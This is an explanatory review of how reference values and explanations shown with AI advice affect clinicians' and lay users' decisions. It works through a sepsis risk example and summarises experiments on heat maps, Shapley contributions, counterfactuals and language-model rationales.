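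The display could state the judgement behind its threshold: "This hospital alerts at 15%, which treats one missed case as equal to about six false alarms." A doctor with a frail patient whom large amounts of fluid could harm would then have a reason to use a higher threshold. She could also question the ratio, which is hard to do when the screen shows only a red line.

### Harm anchors on laboratory results

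Some of the clearest experiments on reference values tested patients reading laboratory results, without any AI. In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) noted that many people treat every result outside the normal range as equally urgent. They tested a second reference called a harm anchor, a line further along the scale labelled "many doctors are not concerned until here".

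The researchers asked 1,618 US adults to imagine looking at their own results online. Everyone saw a slightly abnormal result and then a much worse one for each of three tests: platelets (blood cells that help clotting), the liver enzyme ALT, and creatinine. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four number lines. The first showed only the normal range, and the second added the harm anchor. The third used coloured categories such as "borderline high", and the fourth used a colour gradient.

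The table shows how many people would contact a doctor urgently or go to a hospital about the slightly abnormal result.

| Result | Normal range only | With harm anchor |
|---|---|---|
| ALT 80 U/L | 55.8% | 34.7% |
| Creatinine 2.2 mg/dL | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Platelets 135 × 10⁹/L | 50.0% | 44.2% |

For ALT and creatinine, the anchor also lowered ratings of urgency compared with all three other displays. On a six-point scale, the average rating for ALT was 3.08 with the anchor and 4.00 with the normal range alone. People rated the much worse results about equally urgent in every display, so the anchor didn't make them complacent about those. The anchor had little effect for platelets. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest this is because even a platelet result modestly outside the normal range can mean a significant change in risk, whereas ALT has a narrow normal range on a long scale, so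 a result can be far outside the range without being urgent.

The experiment shows that people respond to a suitable second reference line. It doesn't show whether they would notice an unsuitable one, because the researchers and their clinical colleagues placed every line where they thought most patients would start to need urgent attention. Their creatinine line, set at 3.0, would be falsely reassuring for a patient whose creatinine had risen from 0.9 to 2.2 in a week. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may disagree about where a line belongs and that it should vary with the patient.

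An alert threshold drawn on a risk scale would resemble a harm anchor. It might stop doctors from worrying about every patient above the ward average, but it might also stop them from looking at a patient whose 14% risk falls below the threshold. Doctors know more about the tests than these participants did and can examine the patient, so the effect may differ in size for them.

Other experiments with patients had mixed results. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies. In one, 20 kidney transplant patients judged their risk no more accurately with either of two redesigned displays than with a standard one. In another, older adults who saw graphical displays rated low-risk results as more serious than people who saw other formats. Some patients also assumed that a high level of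 HDL cholesterol was bad, although it usually goes with a lower risk of heart disease. A reference value therefore needs to show which direction is worse.

### Unsuitable references

The normal range describes healthy people, which can make it the wrong target for someone who is ill. In *Improving the Understanding of Test Results by Substituting (Not Adding) Goal Ranges*, Scherer, Witteman and colleagues (2018) tested this with HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Their display gave a normal range of 4.5–5.7%, but people with type 2 diabetes often have a higher target, and some research has linked very strict blood sugar control in older patients to more deaths.

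The researchers asked 6,766 US adults to imagine that they had diabetes and that their doctor had set a goal of 6.5–7.5%. Half received a result of 6.2%, which is above the normal range but below the goal. The display showed the normal range, the goal range or both.

| Display | Knew that 6.2% was below the goal | Knew that the next result should be higher |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range only | 13% | 23% |
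| Both ranges | 42% | 34% |
| Goal range only | 53% | 51% |

Everyone had read about the goal a moment earlier, but few used it unless it was on the display, and the normal range distracted people even when the goal was shown beside it. Among participants who actually had diabetes, 36% of those who saw both ranges knew that 6.2% was below the goal, up from 14% of those who saw the normal range alone. Seeing both ranges did not clearly help them recognize that the next result should be higher. Only 27% knew this, compared with 23% who saw the normal range alone and 44% who saw the goal alone. Scherer and colleagues suggest that advice to keep their blood sugar down may have taught these patients to aim for the normal range, though some may have been thinking of their own real goals.

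This is a form of anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have seen even when a better one is available. Adding the right reference value may not be enough if the wrong one stays on the screen. If a sepsis display compares a 71-year-old with the average for the whole ward, replacing that average with one for patients of a similar age might work better than showing both.

The appropriate normal range can depend on age, sex and laboratory. A heart rate of 118 is fast for an adult at rest but ordinary for a baby, and laboratories commonly use a lower range of haemoglobin for women than for men. The same result can also be normal under one laboratory's range and abnormal under another's. In *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients’ Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results* (Zikmund-Fisher, Exe and Witteman, 2014), the display gave a normal range of 3.8–6.4%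 for HbA1c. A result of 6.2% would be normal on that display and high on the one Scherer and colleagues used. A system that combines records from several hospitals should therefore show each result with the range of the laboratory that ran the test.

The choice of comparison group causes similar problems for outputs. Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 health professionals, and four of them warned that a badly chosen group could introduce bias. Five said that seeing a patient beside a group made their clinical experience visible and gave them more confidence in their judgement. That confidence would be misplaced if the group was badly chosen. Even a group that closely resembles the patient can make a bad situation look normal. If a ward treats infections late, its sepsis rate will be high, and a patient with an 18% risk of sepsis will look average. Similarly, a pupil who is far behind can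 look average in a school where most pupils are far behind.

### Reference values beside AI advice

Evidence on professionals who see reference values with an AI's output is thin. The most direct test is by Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. They asked US oncologists to estimate how many months three fictitious patients with advanced lung cancer would live, and 51 completed the survey. The oncologists then read a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and estimated again. Each oncologist saw three kinds of prediction, one per patient:

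- an absolute prediction, such as a life expectancy of 18 to 24 months
- a relative one, such as a poor prognosis "in comparison to your entire panel", meaning all the oncologist's patients
- both together

The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of a benchmark they had updated from an established lung cancer index. Without the algorithm, 54.9% of estimates were accurate, compared with 82.3% with the absolute prediction and 88.2% with both the absolute and relative predictions. The relative prediction alone did not significantly improve accuracy (56.8%).

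The comparison favoured the absolute prediction, because the oncologists had to give a number of months and could copy it from a range centred on the benchmark. The relative prediction was only a word such as "good" or "poor", which is much less informative than a percentile. Its meaning also depended on which other patients the oncologist treated. A patient expected to live 21 months may have a good prognosis among people with advanced lung cancer and a poor one among people with early breast cancer. The experiment shows that a vague comparison can't replace the number a user needs, but a base rate or percentile may still be useful beside that number.

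Although their estimates improved, the oncologists changed only 1.3% of their recommendations on planning future care and 0.7% of those on referral to palliative care. They had already recommended both for nearly all patients with a poor prognosis, so there was little room for change in those cases. Parikh and colleagues suggest that, for the other patients, the predictions may not have moved the oncologists' estimates past their own thresholds for acting. The experiment couldn't measure over-reliance because every prediction agreed with the benchmark.

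*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* included wrong advice. Its 46 lay participants decided from symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers first told them in words how common each disease was, describing dengue as "very rare" in Europe. Participants then worked with two models, one trained on equal numbers of each disease and one trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers chose 60 cases for each model so that it was right in half of them.

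Advice from the skewed model doubled the odds that participants chose dengue rather than a cold. As the trials went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice. Knowing the base rate at the start evidently didn't stop the model's repeated predictions of a rare disease from influencing them.

Participants also rejected much of the skewed model's good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. The researchers think participants noticed the bias and stopped trusting the model even when it was right. Base rates may also have contributed. The test cases came from a dataset with equal numbers of each disease, so anyone who rejected dengue because it is very rare in Europe was applying a base rate that didn't fit these patients. Every participant received the same description,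 so the experiment can't separate the two explanations or show whether a base rate beside each piece of advice would have helped.

None of these experiments tested professionals who make decisions about credit, bail or education. An adequate experiment in any of these fields would give all users the same cases and outputs, and vary only the reference value. One group would see the output alone, and others would see it with a base rate, a percentile or a threshold. The experiment would need to include some wrong outputs, to test whether users use the outputs correctly, and some unsuitable reference values, such as an average from the wrong age group, to test whether users notice the problem.

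For risk estimates, the experimenters could also set the penalties for the two mistakes in advance. If the penalty for a missed case were 5.7 times the penalty for a false alarm, participants should act at a risk of 18% but not at 10%. A base rate that led them to act at 10%, or a reassuring average that stopped them from acting at 18%, would then count as making their decisions worse, even if they found the display clear or trustworthy.

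## Reasons: feature contributions, similar cases and counterfactuals

A doctor who sees that a patient's 18% risk is above both the ward average and the alert threshold may still want to know why it is so high. Developers can offer several kinds of reason, each suited to a different question.

| Kind of reason | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | How far did each input move the output from a baseline? | Lactate added 8.0 points to the ward average of 4% |
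| Heat map | Which parts of an image affected the output most? | A red patch over the lower left lung on a chest X-ray |
| Similar cases | What happened to earlier patients with similar data? | Of the 50 most similar patients, 9 developed sepsis |
| Counterfactual | What change in the inputs would have changed the output? | No alert if the lactate had been below 2.35 |
| What-if curve | How does the output change as one input varies? | The risk rises by 4 points for each extra mmol/L of lactate |

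Similar cases describe old records and the other four types of explanation describe the model, so none of them describes the illness. If a model gives everyone over 80 a high risk of pneumonia, its prediction will be bad even when the explanation accurately lists age as a reason.

### Feature contributions

Suppose the sepsis system adds 0.15 percentage points of risk for each beat per minute of heart rate, 4 for each mmol/L of lactate and 0.09 for each year of age. This is a linear model, meaning that it adds up weighted inputs. The baseline is the average patient on the ward, who has a heart rate of 84, a lactate of 1.1 and an age of 61. The model estimates that patient's risk at 4%.

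Developers often use Shapley values to divide up the 14 points between the baseline and the patient's 18%. The method comes from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings among the players. In a linear model with independent inputs, meaning that no input gives any information about another, the Shapley contribution of an input is

weight × (patient's value − baseline value).

| Input | Patient | Ward average | Calculation | Contribution |
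|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 118 | 84 | 0.15 × 34 | 5.1 points |
| Lactate | 3.1 | 1.1 | 4 × 2.0 | 8.0 points |
| Age | 71 | 61 | 0.09 × 10 | 0.9 points |
| Total | | | | 14.0 points |

The doctor can use these numbers to decide which value to check first. A wrong lactate value could be the only reason for the alert, but if the age is wrong by ten years, the risk is still about 17%, which is high enough to trigger it.

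The contributions would differ if the developers had chosen the average intensive care patient as the baseline. That patient has a heart rate of 105, a lactate of 2.6, an age of 66 and a risk of 13.6%.

| Input | From the ward average | From the intensive care average |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 5.1 | 1.95 |
| Lactate | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Age | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Total | 14.0 | 4.4 |

The patient, the model and the 18% are the same in both columns. Compared with the ward, lactate is the main reason for the high risk, but compared with intensive care it matters about as much as the heart rate. A contribution can even change sign, as with a heart rate of 95, which adds 1.65 points compared with the ward average but subtracts 1.5 compared with intensive care. A bar chart of contributions is therefore hard to interpret without a labelled baseline.

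### Inputs that work together

In many models, the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a different sepsis model also gives the average patient a risk of 4% and this patient 18%. Changing only the heart rate from the average to the patient's value gives a risk of 6%, and changing only the lactate gives 8%. If the heart rate changes first, it adds 2 points and the lactate then adds 12. If the lactate changes first, it adds 4 and the heart rate adds 10. The Shapley method averages over both orders, which gives the heart rate 6 points and the lactate 8.

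With *M* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the patient's values and the rest have the baseline values. A model with 15 inputs has 16,384 such sets for each input, so software often estimates the result. In a linear model, an input adds the same amount in every order, which is why the simple formula works there.

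Developers must also choose how to handle correlated inputs. Very ill patients tend to have both a fast heart rate and a high lactate, so some versions of the method attribute part of the lactate's effect to the heart rate. Other versions don't, and the contributions for the same prediction can therefore differ.

A simpler method, Occlusion-1, resets one input at a time to the baseline and records how far the output falls. In the example above, it gives the heart rate 10 points and the lactate 12. These add up to 22, although the patient is only 14 points above the baseline, because resetting either input also removes the effect the two have together, so that effect is counted twice.

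*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using QCancer, an algorithm that estimates cancer risk. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker. In one fictitious case, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing had a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. The six largest Occlusion-1 contributions add up to 108 percentage points. Without difficulty swallowing, the risk would have been about 1%, but the text version stated that this symptom "increased this risk by 30.793%", which many readers would take to mean an increase of about a third.

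Members of the public and medical students trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more than the Shapley ones and felt they understood them better. But only the text version of Occlusion-1 did better than the Shapley chart, so people may simply have preferred text to charts. Rago and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which showing general practitioners a chart of contributions did not make them trust QCancer more or follow it more.

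### Heat maps

A heat map shows how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output. Software can make one by covering a small patch of the image and running the model again. If covering part of the left lung on an X-ray lowers the pneumonia score from 80% to 45%, the software colours that part red, but it leaves the shoulder blank if covering it lowers the score by only one percentage point. Other methods calculate how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel.

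LIME, another common method, also works on text. It deletes words from a review at random, records how the model's output changes, fits a simple linear model to the results, and highlights the words with the largest weights. The linear model only approximates the original, so a highlighted word may have mattered less than it seems.

A heat map shows which part of an image affected the model's output, but not what in that part affected it. A red patch on the left lung could mean that the model responded to the dense tissue of pneumonia, to fluid from heart failure, or to a mark that one hospital's X-ray machine leaves in that area. A doctor who sees pneumonia there will probably assume that the model detected it too.

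### Similar cases

To find similar cases, the software represents each patient as a list of numbers and looks for the lists closest to the new patient's. For images, it usually takes the numbers from inside the neural network.

Which earlier patients count as similar depends on how the developer scales each measurement. The patient in the sepsis case has a heart rate of 118 and a lactate of 3.1. Suppose one earlier patient had a heart rate of 117 and a lactate of 1.3, and a second had a heart rate of 100 and a lactate of 3.0. On the raw numbers, the first is far closer despite a nearly normal lactate, because the second patient's heart rate differs by 18 beats per minute. If the developer counts 20 beats per minute as equal to 1 mmol/L of lactate, the second patient is closer.

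Similar cases let a doctor open the old records and find facts the model never used. The doctor may notice, for example, that most of the matched patients had just had surgery and this one hasn't. A caseworker could do the same with the records of earlier families.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) distinguishes support that explains an AI's decision from support that helps a doctor verify it. Similar cases can serve either purpose. If the system predicts pneumonia and retrieves only images of pneumonia, the radiologist sees several supporting examples even when the prediction is wrong. If it retrieves the closest images for each possible diagnosis, the radiologist can compare them. But retrieval doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the skin-lesion experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, similar images with known diagnoses did not improve accuracy.

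### Counterfactuals

The software finds a counterfactual by searching for a small change in the inputs that would change the output. The patient's risk is 18% and the alert threshold is 15%, so the risk would have to fall by slightly more than 3 points. Several changes would do this:

- a lactate below 2.35
- a heart rate below 98
- a lactate of 2.7 together with a heart rate of 108
- an age of 37

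Someone has to decide which of these changes counts as the smallest, since there is no natural way to compare 0.75 mmol/L of lactate with 20 beats per minute. Designers often leave out inputs that nobody can change, such as age. That makes sense if the user wants to know what to do, but age might be the most informative input for checking whether the system is fair. For example, a loan officer would want to know that an applicant would have been accepted at 37.

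A counterfactual can be close to useful advice when changing the inputs also changes the outcome the user cares about. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a system that assesses the movements of people recovering from a stroke. Its counterfactuals show how an abnormal movement would have to change to count as normal, and a therapist can judge whether that change is a sensible goal. In the sepsis case, treating the counterfactual as a goal would be a mistake, because a drug that lowered the patient's heart rate to 97 would stop the alert without treating the infection.

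*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 118 people without medical expertise saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heat map. The counterfactuals scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These are attitudes, and the participants could hardly judge whether a diagnosis was right.

### Conclusions that a reason doesn't support

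Users often read a list of feature contributions as a list of things to change. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who provide a ranking of influential inputs and believe they have explained the model, while decision-makers want to know what would happen if they intervened.

A feature's contribution doesn't show users how the risk would change if the feature's value changed. Both a fever and an unusually low temperature can be signs of sepsis, so a model might add 3 points to a patient's risk score for a temperature of 35.2 °C and 5 points for 39.5 °C. The 3 points show that the patient's temperature raised the risk compared with the baseline, but not whether a higher temperature would raise or lower it.

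Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this kind of misreading with a system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine lay people about an applicant who had scored 31. Participants saw feature contributions, a counterfactual and what-if curves, one at a time. For each explanation, they answered four questions:

- Which inputs mattered most?
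- Did a particular input help or hurt the applicant?
- What would happen to the score if that input rose?
- What could the applicant change to score 50?

None of the three explanations could answer all four questions, but participants rarely noticed this. All nine correctly read from the contributions which inputs mattered most. Four also thought the contributions showed what would happen if an input rose, and three treated the contributions as advice on what to change. One reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Seven participants assumed that the inputs changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones. In the sepsis case, someone who made this assumption after reading "no alert if the lactate had been below 2.35" would overlook the heart rate, which contributed 5.1 points.

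Participants then saw all three explanations together. This gave them everything they needed to answer the questions, but it didn't reliably correct their mistakes. Some kept using their favourite explanation for every question and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation.

In a larger online experiment, 316 people saw either feature contributions or what-if curves, with a short note on what the explanation showed. One group received nothing else. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation didn't contain the answer to their question and why. A third group's chatbot did the same, then showed another explanation that did contain the answer. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of them, the right answer was that they couldn't tell from the explanation.

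| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot stated the limits | Chatbot also showed another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Contributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who saw only the contributions scored 49.3% overall, less than the 60% they would have scored by answering "cannot tell" every time. People who used the chatbot also got more of the answerable questions right, so they seem to have learned more than to say "cannot tell".

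The first group's note on what the explanation showed evidently wasn't enough. A designer could try adding a sentence about what it doesn't show, such as "These bars don't tell you what would happen if a value changed", but Xuan and colleagues didn't test such a sentence on its own. Their chatbot sessions took about seven minutes on average, which a doctor could spare during training but not at every alert. The groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the explanation to understand, so a questionnaire about clarity wouldn't have revealed the problem. The participants were lay people who answered questions about explanations, so the study doesn't show how often doctors or loan officers make the same mistakes, or how those mistakes affect their decisions.

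### Checking the advice or being persuaded by it

The main argument for giving reasons is that an expert can check them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that Deasy and colleagues built to predict deaths in intensive care. On inspection, a visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor of death. This works as long as priests visit the dying, but the model could go wrong if visiting habits changed. No accuracy figure would have revealed this problem, but anyone who knows hospitals can see it when shown the predictor.

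The argument against showing reasons is that they mostly make advice more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. The best-known evidence comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a set of experiments with 1,626 online participants. In two tasks, people judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions.

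One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw reasons. For the reviews, the reasons were highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer, and some groups also saw highlights that supported the opposite answer. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones. Participants learned the right answer after each item.

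People judged the beer reviews correctly 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Adding reasons did not significantly improve accuracy in the other tasks either, even when a person had chosen the highlights.

This overall result combines two opposite effects. In the beer and law school tasks, reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

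Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate. The AI was right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so disagreeing more often helps only if people disagree mainly with its wrong answers. Participants liked this version when a person had chosen the phrases shown as evidence. For the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

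Those participants were online workers, so experts might have been harder to fool. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map for each prediction.

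| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

All changes are measured from the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI. Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave much of the harm in place.

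A heat map that should reveal a model's bias can still be hard to interpret. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the mistake, a clinician would have to notice that the red area was on bone, realize that thin bones are a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. They would also have to rule out that the model was responding to the lung behind the ribs.

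### Reasons in the user's own terms

A clearer explanation could name the sign that the model found. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that tells melanomas from harmless moles and explains its answer by describing the relevant features in dermatologists' terms and marking them on the image. A dermatologist who reads that a lesion has an irregular border on one side can look at that side and disagree.

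The system's reasons largely matched dermatologists' own. Dermatologists also trusted it more than an AI without explanations and were more confident in their own diagnoses. But a system that gives familiar reasons for a wrong diagnosis could be especially persuasive.

In a later experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a camera tracked their eyes (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 2025). Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations than with the AI's answer alone. With equal numbers of melanomas and moles, that is about one more correct diagnosis in 36. Dermatologists looked at more points on the image when they disagreed with the AI or the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental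 effort.

This is among the better results for explanations because it compares experts who saw reasons with experts who saw only the AI's answer. But it measures overall accuracy, so it can't show whether the experts who saw reasons caught more of the AI's mistakes. The eye movements suggest that disagreement made experts look harder whether or not they saw explanations.

Researchers have rarely compared several kinds of reason with the same professionals. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2022), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, did this with 41 medical practitioners. YangLu, in *Clinical decision support*, describes the task. Participants used a mock-up of a familiar prescribing tool to confirm or reject prescriptions, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice came without an explanation or with one of four kinds:

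- a local explanation, about this particular recommendation
- an example-based explanation, using similar cases
- a counterfactual
- a global explanation, about how the model works in general

In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, how much practitioners felt an explanation helped them judge the AI depended on the kind of explanation and on whether the display suited the demands of their job. According to the study's published highlights, explanations in general can also introduce over-reliance. The study measured self-reported trust, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find helpful than of which kind of explanation leads to the most correct decisions.

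### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Users | Reason | Accuracy compared with the AI's output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | Online workers | Highlighted words | 88% instead of 89%, not significant |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | 2.3 points higher, not significant |
| Brain scans, in the review of medical imaging | 35 neurosurgeons | Heat map | 88.5% instead of 87.7%, not significant |
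| Chanda and colleagues, eye tracking | 76 dermatologists | Named features marked on the image | 2.8 points higher, significant |

The tasks differ too much to compare these numbers directly, but several design differences help explain why some experiments favour reasons and others don't.

An important factor in whether explanations improve decisions is whether the AI is better than the people it advises. Bansal and colleagues found that in earlier studies where explanations had improved decisions, the AI alone had nearly always done better than people working with it. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone managed 87.0%. When the gap is that large, people can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

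Some experiments also never give participants wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so it couldn't measure over-reliance.

Users also notice some mistakes more easily than others. In the book review task, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer were 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence, the opposite of the result for beer reviews. Most of the AI's mistakes about books were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less, despite the highlights. Such learning depends on feedback, which participants got after every review but a doctor may get days later or never.

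The form of the reason probably matters too. Dermatologists could compare a named feature with the lesion, whereas clinicians with a heat map had to guess what the model had responded to. This may explain the better result in dermatology, but no experiment here gave the same experts both forms on the same cases. The neurosurgeons also had less room to improve, because their accuracy was already high with the AI's prediction alone.

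### When users can check a reason

Reasons help users catch mistakes only if they look wrong more often for wrong recommendations than for right ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 yes/no recommendations, 80 of which are right, and the user follows each one unless its reason looks wrong.

| | Revealing reasons | Uninformative reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice whose reason looks wrong | 8 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
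| Wrong advice whose reason looks wrong | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 72 + 2 = 74 |

Following every recommendation would give 80 correct decisions. The revealing reasons add four to that, and the uninformative ones cost six, because the user rejects more good advice than bad. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and reasons look wrong for a share *u* of its right advice and a share *v* of its wrong advice, rejecting suspicious advice improves accuracy only when

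(1 − *p*)*v* > *pu*.

*v* has to be more than four times *u* for a system that is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times *u* for one that is right 95% of the time. An expert who overrules a very accurate system because they distrust its reasons will therefore usually be wrong, even if the reasons are fairly good at revealing mistakes.

When a reason looks odd, users can look for more evidence before deciding whether to overrule the system. This is easiest when the reason points to something they can check separately. For example, a social worker who sees that three earlier reports raised a child's score can open the reports, and a teacher who sees that poor attendance lowered a pupil's placement can ask whether the pupil was ill.

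Checking is much harder when the reason describes a pattern only the model can detect, or when many inputs interact and no single one explains the result. It is also of little use if it takes as long as deciding the case from scratch. A list of feature contributions can't reveal facts the model never received.

Experimenters can test whether users read the reasons by giving them false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases. They decided first alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation whose contributions the researchers had shuffled among the inputs. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense, and the clinicians didn't know the explanations were false. If shuffled explanations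 raise clinicians' confidence as much as real ones do, the increase doesn't depend on whether the explanations are correct.

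## Written rationales and cited sources

A language model can turn the data on a case into a paragraph of reasons. For the sepsis patient, the doctor might read: "This patient is at high risk of sepsis. The heart rate of 118 and the lactate of 3.1 suggest that the tissues are short of oxygen, and the nurse has noted new confusion." This is easier to read than a chart of feature contributions, and every fact in it may be true. But the sepsis model used only heart rate, lactate and age, so the confusion in the nurse's note can't be one of the reasons for its 18% estimate.

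That can affect the decision. A doctor who reads the paragraph will probably assume that the 18% already includes this fact, but might put the patient's risk higher if they knew that the model lacks it.

### How a language model produces reasons

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and picks one of the likelier ones. That text includes the user's question, any data about the case, and what the model has already written.

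If the model gives its answer first, that answer shapes the reasons it writes next. After "high risk", it will most likely list reasons for a high risk, whether or not those reasons affected the answer. If the model writes the reasons first, they can influence the answer, but so can the rest of the text. When a doctor types "I'm worried about sepsis, what do you think?", the model may give only the lactate as its reason, then answer "high risk" partly because of the doctor's worry.

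Developers also use language models to explain the output of a different model, as in the sepsis example. The language model receives the prediction and some data about the case, but not the calculation that connects them, so it can only generate reasons that support the prediction. Developers could give it the feature contributions to put into words. The prose would then be about as accurate as the contributions, as long as the language model added nothing to them.

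Researchers call a rationale faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. They can test faithfulness by changing an input and checking whether the output changes. Replacing the patient's lactate with the ward average lowers the risk from 18% to 10%, so the lactate was a real reason. Deleting the note about confusion leaves the risk at 18%. Users can't tell from how well a rationale reads whether it would pass this test.

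### What a user can check

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if it leads the user to something they can check.

| Part of the rationale | Example | How the doctor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the patient | The lactate is 3.1 | Open the laboratory record |
| A general medical claim | A high lactate can be a sign of sepsis | Read the guideline that the rationale cites |
| A step from the facts to the conclusion | Sepsis explains these readings better than dehydration does | Examine the patient and use their own training |
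| A claim about the model | The lactate raised the estimate | Change the lactate and run the model again |

The rationale is an argument that uses the laboratory record and the guideline as evidence. Good evidence for one part of the argument doesn't establish the other parts. A guideline may confirm that a high lactate can be a sign of sepsis, but this patient's lactate may be high because they had a seizure an hour ago.

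### Rationales for a skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written rationales with other explanations, for lay people and for doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The finer detail here comes from the preprint, whose main figures match those in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a trade-press account of the published version.

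In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave a prediction for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on 10 of each person's 12. They randomly assigned each person to one of four displays: the prediction with the classifier's confidence, a heat map, similar images that all had the predicted diagnosis, or a written rationale.

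GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave it each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis in short bullet points. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else, which left little room for doubt or contrary evidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the tone more confident.

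Half of the participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's advice. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw it.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

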